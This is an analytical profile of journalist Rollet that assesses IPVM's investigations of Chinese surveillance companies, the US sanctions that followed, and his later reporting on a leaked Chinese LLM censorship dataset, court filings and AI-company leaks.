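Tiandy, a camera maker in Tianjin, was little known outside China when IPVM investigated it in July 2021. Tiandy's public software kit for developers included a test for Uyghurs and a score from 0 to 100 for whether a face belonged to an ethnic minority, which it counted as a yes above 50. Tiandy also sold police forces a "smart interrogation table" that came with tiger chairs, which are metal and hold a detainee by the hands and legs. Human Rights Watch has reported that Chinese police kept people in such chairs for days. IPVM's *Tiandy PRC China Surveillance Giant* acknowledges that there was no public evidence of large police contracts in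 Xinjiang, where Tiandy had an office of about 40 people. Tiandy did not answer questions but deleted its pages about the tables.

That December IPVM reported that Tiandy was selling to the Iranian state. *Targeting Tiandy* (2022), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, credits IPVM with obtaining contract documents on sales to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, police and military. The memo also relies on Tiandy's Iranian website and on a deleted Instagram post about video recorders for the Iranian military. The recorders contained Intel chips. Rollet's role is uncertain because both the memo and CPO Magazine's *Chinese Company Found to be Selling Video Surveillance Systems to Iran* attribute the work to IPVM without naming a reporter.

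IPVM had sent its first Tiandy article to Intel, which promised to "look into this matter". By December 2022 Intel had stopped doing business with Tiandy, "following an internal review".

### Did the reporting lead to sanctions?

According to a March 2025 profile on Live Forever Club, a website about longevity, Rollet's work contributed to American sanctions on four technology companies, including China's largest AI firm. The profile doesn't name them. The AI firm is probably SenseTime, but IPVM investigated at least six companies that the United States later penalised, so it is unclear which four the profile means.

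| Company | IPVM's reports | Later American measure |
|---|---|---|
| Hikvision | October 2018 | Entity List, October 2019 |
| Dahua | November 2018 | Entity List, October 2019 |
| SenseTime | January and September 2021 | Investment ban, 10 December 2021 |
| Megvii | December 2020 and January 2021 | Investment ban, 16 December 2021 |
| Tiandy | July and December 2021 | Entity List, December 2022 |
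| Uniview | Early 2023 | Entity List, December 2024 |

The dates alone are weak evidence that the reports caused what followed. Megvii and SenseTime had been on the Entity List since October 2019, before any of the reports on them in the table. Other journalists and human rights groups were investigating the same companies, often with the same documents.

SenseTime is the best case for the claim. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Perpetrators of Serious Human Rights Abuse* (2021) justified the investment ban partly on the grounds that a SenseTime subsidiary's patent applications had highlighted its ability to identify Uyghurs wearing beards, sunglasses and masks. IPVM had publicised SenseTime's patents eleven months earlier, with Rollet as a spokesman. But the Treasury does not mention IPVM, and its staff could have found the patents themselves or read about them elsewhere.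 When the notice refers to press reports about software that "looks exclusively for Uyghurs", it closely follows a sentence from the New York Times in April 2019.

IPVM had also found a gap in the earlier restrictions. In 2020 the Commerce Department changed SenseTime's entry on the Entity List so that it covered only a subsidiary, Beijing SenseTime. IPVM noticed in the company's 672-page share prospectus that SenseTime considered the rest of its business free to buy American technology. IPVM took the finding to Axios, which published *Scoop* (2021) on 29 September, ten weeks before the Treasury acted. The investment ban did not close the gap, because it stopped Americans from buying SenseTime's shares but did not restrict exports. The ban led SenseTime to postpone its share offering in Hong Kong, according to the South China Morning Post.

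Six days after the SenseTime decision, the Treasury put Megvii and seven other companies under the same ban. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms* (2021) accuses all eight of supporting the biometric tracking of minorities, especially Uyghurs. IPVM's reports on Megvii cover the same subject, as does much other reporting.

The link between the reporting and the decision is easier to trace for Tiandy. The Commerce Department blacklisted the company because of human rights violations in China and sales of American technology to the Revolutionary Guards, according to Biometric Update's *US blacklists Tiandy Technologies as Intel washes its hands*. IPVM had reported on both, and the think tank's memo, which used IPVM's documents to argue for a listing, came out two weeks before the decision. IPVM's work plausibly helped, though the decision may already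 have been under way when the memo appeared.

Rollet and Healy wrote the 2023 investigation of Uniview's work for Chinese security forces. A bill against the company followed in Congress within about a month, and the Entity List decision came nearly two years later.

IPVM probably contributed to what followed in the cases of SenseTime and Tiandy. There is much less evidence that Rollet himself did, and none of the official notices that give reasons for the SenseTime and Megvii bans name him.

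### Recognition

Journalists have quoted Rollet as an authority on the industry as well as on his own findings. For example, he explained in Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled* that Dahua's banner alarm was for large Chinese customers, usually the police. He shared the Loeb Award for work at the Wall Street Journal, and there is no sign of an individual prize for his IPVM reporting.

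IPVM has received more recognition than Rollet has. Marco Rubio, then a senator, told McLaughlin that research from firms like IPVM was "critical" to understanding the Chinese Communist Party, and the Congressional-Executive Commission on China has noted its work. Healy was invited to give expert evidence to the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial panel in London that examined China's treatment of the Uyghurs, and testified in 2021. His report, *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (2021), covers many of the same companies as Rollet's articles.

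Rollet shared a byline with Allison Hung on an article about the censorship of pro-LGBT content by Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. A report on a Shanghai police system that notifies the authorities when foreign journalists book flights or train tickets appeared under the name "IPVM Team", so its byline does not establish his role.

### Criticism from Hikvision and China

Hikvision's main complaint is that IPVM campaigns against it while claiming to report on it. In July 2021 the company left the Security Industry Association, an American trade body, and blamed IPVM, which was also a member. In its resignation letter, Hikvision called IPVM's staff "bullies" with "opaque financial motives" and accused them of placing misleading stories in the mainstream press, then using those stories to lobby Congress and the Federal Communications Commission. In January 2022 Axios reported that Hikvision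 had asked congressional ethics officials to investigate whether IPVM had broken lobbying disclosure rules.

IPVM answered that its money comes from memberships and training courses, and that Hikvision could not understand a publication that turned down its advertising. IPVM also pointed out that Hikvision had not said the association was investigating it for breaking the association's ethics code and had recently expelled Dahua. Hikvision had also claimed that IPVM held seats on the association's board, which the association's chief executive confirmed was false.

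But the investigation began with a complaint that IPVM itself had filed in March 2021. IPVM also told a reader that it had led a "campaign" against unethical conduct independently of the American government, and had encouraged the government to take the matter more seriously. Healy went further in 2021 by helping a former Xinjiang detainee, Ovalbek Turdakun, and his family travel from Kyrgyzstan to Turkey. They later went on to the United States. Healy does not consider IPVM an advocacy organisation, but Honovich endorsed what he did and told McLaughlin that nobody can "both sides" surveillance in Xinjiang.

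Hikvision has a point about IPVM's neutrality, which gives readers reason to be somewhat cautious about the adjectives in IPVM's articles and its conclusions about motives. It gives them much less reason to doubt the documents, several of which Hikvision wrote and then deleted.

Hikvision criticised Rollet by name in its *Partner Letter on IPVMs July 2023 Inquiry* (2023). Rollet had emailed the company about a forthcoming report that people were selling child sexual abuse material filmed through hacked Hikvision cameras. Hikvision called the inquiry malicious and questioned the "humanity" of IPVM's reporters if they had seen such videos without immediately telling the police. The letter reproduced his email in full, which weakened Hikvision's criticism, because Rollet had written that IPVM was not suggesting Hikvision supported or profited from the trade and that it would report the groups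 to the FBI before publication. Hikvision could still fairly ask why IPVM had not gone to the FBI first, and said it had contacted the bureau as soon as it received the email.

The Chinese state has mostly attacked IPVM rather than Rollet. It blocked IPVM's website in 2018, and in 2022 the state-backed newspaper China Daily called IPVM a "mass surveillance company". In March 2025, after Rollet had left for TechCrunch, China's commerce ministry added IPVM to its export control list, alongside American defence and drone companies. The listing bars Chinese exporters from sending IPVM goods that have both civilian and military uses.

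## Reporting on AI companies from leaks, filings and unnamed sources

At TechCrunch, which had published findings with IPVM in 2021, Rollet began covering companies that publish few documents comparable to tenders. Private AI companies in the United States do not have to disclose their contracts, their valuations or how they organise their staff. Rollet relied more on leaked data, court papers and unnamed sources, so readers can often verify less of his reporting themselves.

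### The leaked Chinese dataset

On 26 March 2025 TechCrunch published Rollet's "Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine". The article described 133,000 pieces of Chinese text. Someone had prepared them for a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and included instructions for sorting them by subject.

Marc Hofer, who writes a newsletter called NetAskari, found the data on an unsecured server linked to Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, and gave Rollet a sample. The China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, had published its own analysis two days before Rollet's report. The group had examined only a small portion of the files, which totaled hundreds of gigabytes. The two reports agree on the main points, but both rely on Hofer's account of where the data came from.

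Rollet's examples included a business owner's complaint about local police shaking down entrepreneurs, a post about run-down rural towns where only old people and children were left, and a report that the Communist Party had expelled an official for believing in superstition. The word "Taiwan" appeared more than 15,000 times. The China Media Project found material ranging from official announcements to sensational opinion pieces by independent bloggers, most of it published between February and December 2024. The articles included advice for families whose relatives the Shanghai police had detained without charge.

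Each article came with the same prompt, which instructed the model to act as "a meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management", read the article and choose one of 38 categories. Some categories, such as culture and sports, were harmless. Military affairs, social developments and current political affairs had the highest priority. The social category covered emergencies and "livelihood contradictions", roughly meaning grievances about daily life, and the political one mentioned Taiwan. The model returned its choice in JSON, a standard format that other software can read.

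A language model can classify a text by what it is about, even if none of the expected words appear. A keyword filter looks only for particular strings of characters, so it misses criticism that avoids them and catches harmless posts that contain them. People in China have long used puns, nicknames and historical allusions to get past such filters. Rollet reported that the instructions covered political satire, including historical analogies about current politicians. One text in the data used an old idiom about monkeys scattering when their tree falls, meaning that followers quickly desert someone who loses power. A keyword filter would probably miss this, because "monkeys" is too ordinary a word to ban.

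Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, told Rollet that a model trained on such instructions would make state control of information much more efficient and precise. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) repeated his argument that July and reported that some analysts expected AI to replace a system that needed thousands of human censors. That prediction probably goes too far, since the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that AI tools in China do the first scan and human reviewers still make the final judgments, especially in ambiguous cases. Human reviewers are still needed partly because decoding coded language often takes deep familiarity with Chinese culture. The China Media Project also found that some articles in the leaked data did not fit neatly into the scheme, such as stories about officials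 sentenced for corruption, which appeared under both social developments and political affairs.

The leak does not show who built the system. Rollet warned that finding the data on a Baidu server did not implicate Baidu, because all kinds of organisations rent space from such companies. The China Media Project acknowledged that it could not confirm Baidu as the source, but later wrote that the dataset "strongly suggests" Baidu was using AI to automate the work of human reviewers. Rollet's more cautious reading is the better one. In July, Global Voices still described the dataset's exact origin as unknown.

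The connection to the Chinese government is also an inference, based mainly on the system's stated purpose of "public opinion" work. Michael Caster of Article 19, a free-expression group, told Rollet that China's internet regulator oversees such work and that the term usually means censorship and propaganda. But public opinion monitoring has also been a commercial industry in China since about 2008. Local governments made up 57 per cent of its clients in 2013, according to a Chinese newspaper cited by the China Media Project, and companies also pay for it to protect their brands. The three priority categories do point to a government customer, since a company monitoring its brand would have little reason to prioritise military news. Still, a contractor could have built the system hoping to sell it to officials and never found a buyer.

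It is also unclear whether anyone used the system. The China Media Project pasted the prompt and an article into Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, and got a category back, so the instructions work, but this doesn't identify the model the builders used. They may have wanted the answers for live monitoring or as labelled examples for training another model. At least two articles in the data, on Taiwan and North Korea, have since disappeared from the internet, but their authors or the platforms could have removed them for other reasons. The prompt contains instructions for sorting articles, not deleting them, so "censorship machine" in Rollet's headline describes a likely use of the system.

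The Chinese embassy in Washington told TechCrunch that it opposed "groundless attacks and slanders against China" and that China took developing ethical AI seriously. It did not identify the owner of the data.

The dataset is better evidence than the Moyu tender of how a system worked, because it contains the actual instructions to the software. It doesn't identify a buyer, supplier or price, so it is weaker evidence of who wanted the system.

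### A witness in the Google case

In Rollet's reporting on American AI companies, court filings are the closest equivalent to the tenders he used in his reporting on Chinese surveillance companies. In January 2025 he reported for TechCrunch that the US government planned to call Nick Turley, the head of product for OpenAI's ChatGPT, as a witness against Google. A federal judge had ruled in August 2024 that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, and the Justice Department was asking the judge to make Google sell its Chrome browser. According to Adgully's *U.S. antitrust case against Google draws testimony from OpenAI’s Nick Turley*, which summarised Rollet's story, the department had also called on executives from Microsoft and the AI search company Perplexity to testify about the difficulty of competing with Google.

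The story drew on legal filings, so readers did not have to trust an unnamed source. In March, Merrick Wayne, a member of the public, asked the Justice Department for transcripts of Turley's pre-trial testimony. The request, *Turley Transcripts (Department of Justice, Antitrust Division)* (Wayne, 2025), linked to a court status report that already named Turley as a witness.

When Turley testified on 22 April, he was asked whether OpenAI would try to buy Chrome if the court forced a sale. He answered, "Yes, we would, as would many other parties," according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI would buy Google’s Chrome browser, ChatGPT chief says* (2025). Business Standard's *OpenAI would buy Google's Chrome browser, executive testifies at trial* reported that he had testified earlier that day that Google turned down OpenAI's proposal to use Google's search technology in ChatGPT. The judge decided in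 September 2025 not to order the sale.

The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Remedies Responsive Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025), filed at the end of May, confirms Rollet's report. It lists Turley as a live witness and as the person who gave pre-trial testimony on OpenAI's behalf. The same list includes executives from Microsoft and Perplexity.

The filing also shows the limits of court records as evidence. It cites Turley to claim that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, handled far more searches than ChatGPT because of how widely Google distributes its products. The public version gives the comparison with Perplexity (almost thirty times as many searches) but leaves out the figure for ChatGPT. The filing is good evidence that Turley testified, but its interpretation of his testimony is an argument the government wanted the judge to adopt.

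### Documents from inside companies

In June 2025, soon after Rollet joined, Business Insider reported that Scale AI had left confidential training material for Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI in Google Docs that anyone could open. HumanX credits Rollet with breaking the story. Scale hires contractors to write and check the examples that AI companies use to train their models, so its files can reveal what its customers are working on. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Business Insider reviewed dozens of the documents and that outsiders could edit some of them. Weeks before the story, Meta had agreed to invest about $14 billion in Scale.

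Scale said it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing documents publicly from its systems. It did not deny that the files had been open, which supports the main finding. The change meant that readers could no longer check the documents themselves, much as Infinova's deletions had removed the evidence of its business in Xinjiang.

Rollet's story on Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used a similar document. Surge AI, another data-labelling company, had listed which websites its workers could use and which they should avoid when preparing material for Anthropic. Such a list is good evidence of a contractor's instructions but much weaker evidence of everything in Claude's training data, most of which does not come from workers using approved websites.

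Internal memos pose a different problem, because managers write them to persuade their staff. In March 2026 Rollet reported for Business Insider on a memo about Reality Labs, Meta's division for virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses. About 1,000 employees in its developer tools department were to join small "AI-native pods", according to The Decoder's *Meta tests new way of working with "AI-native pods" to boost productivity*. They would get new titles, such as "AI Builder" and "AI Pod Lead", and work beyond their usual specialities, so an engineer might also do design. According to the memo, the change would greatly increase productivity and lead to better products.

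Meta did not dispute the memo. It referred Business Insider to comments by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who had said that AI would change how people worked in 2026 and that projects once requiring large teams could need far fewer people.

Later reporting supported the story. In April, The Star's *Meta transfers top engineers into new AI tooling team* (2026) reported that Meta had made some Reality Labs teams "AI native", with fewer managers, who used AI-generated reports to track the performance of large teams. By then Meta was planning layoffs that could eliminate tens of thousands of jobs. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, says Reuters later obtained a presentation in which Meta's leaders aimed to make teams 60 per cent smaller. It dates the pod experiment to February. Reuters also reported that Meta executives had visited Asia the year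 before and admired how startups there organised themselves around AI.

The memo discusses new titles and better products, while the presentation gives a target for shrinking teams. Rollet reported the memo accurately, but what a company tells its staff about a reorganisation may leave out what they most want to know. A tender is less likely to leave out important details, because suppliers need to know what the buyer wants before they can bid.

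### Stories from unnamed sources

For some stories, such as the collapse of Bench, a Canadian startup that did bookkeeping for small businesses, readers had to rely on Rollet's judgment of people he did not name. Bench had raised $113 million. It closed without warning on 27 December 2024, leaving thousands of customers without access to their accounts shortly before the American tax season. Within days, a San Francisco company, Employer.com, announced that it would buy Bench.

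Rollet reconstructed the collapse and rescue for TechCrunch in January, using unnamed sources for what had happened inside the company. The companies had announced the closure and the sale, but the reasons for the failure are harder to check. Former employees know things that no announcement would include, but people who have just lost their jobs may be inclined to blame management. It helps if several of them agree, though they may have heard the same account from one another.

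In March 2025 Rollet reported that the US Department of Labor was investigating Scale AI under the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal law on minimum wages and overtime. Scale depends on many contractors and would owe them more if the law treated them as employees. In May, shortly before he left TechCrunch, he reported from an unnamed source that the department had dropped the inquiry. Either the department or Scale could easily contradict this claim, so it is safer to publish on one person's word than an account of a boardroom argument. But it does not explain why the department stopped. Officials may have found no violations or had other priorities under the new administration.

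Reporters often rely on unnamed sources for the valuations of private companies, which is risky. In August 2025 Rollet and his co-authors at Business Insider reported a $20 billion valuation for Perplexity. A startup's valuation is the price per share in a funding round multiplied by the total number of shares. Until the round closes, the number is partly a bargaining position. The company and its existing investors gain if a high number is reported, because new investors may see it as the going price.

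According to Hawley, a writer for the technology site VKTR, Perplexity's communications team confirmed that month that the company's annual recurring revenue, the value of its current subscriptions over a full year, had reached $150 million. The confirmation did not cover the $20 billion valuation, which would be about 130 times that revenue.

On 10 September the technology publication The Information reported that Perplexity had secured commitments for $200 million at the same valuation. Malik (2025), in *AI Upstart Perplexity Hits Whopping $20B Valuation With New $200M Raise*, noted that this report also cited people with knowledge of the matter. The valuation had been $14 billion in May and $500 million at the start of 2024. A second report makes the number more likely to be right, especially since it described commitments from investors. But the two publications may have talked to the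 same people, and neither report gives readers a document to check. Hawley wrote without qualification that Perplexity "has raised" the money, so a reader of that article could easily mistake an anonymous claim for an announcement.

By contrast, Dahua had told the Shenzhen Stock Exchange about its contract in Yarkant. Unlike an unnamed source, a company faces legal consequences if it misleads its investors, and it can have its disclosure quoted back to it years later.

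### Public statements on AI

Rollet has made no known public statement on AI safety or on how governments should regulate AI. His appearance at HumanX on 8 April 2026 came closest to the subject. The organisers, not Rollet, wrote the description of his 25-minute session, "The VCs Behind the AI Narrative Machine", in which they claimed that venture capital investors increasingly shape the stories people hear about AI. His stories about censorship, data security and working conditions do not show what rules, if any, he would favour.

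The updated conference biography lists the same stories as the one for April 2026, so it does not show what he published in the second half of that year.
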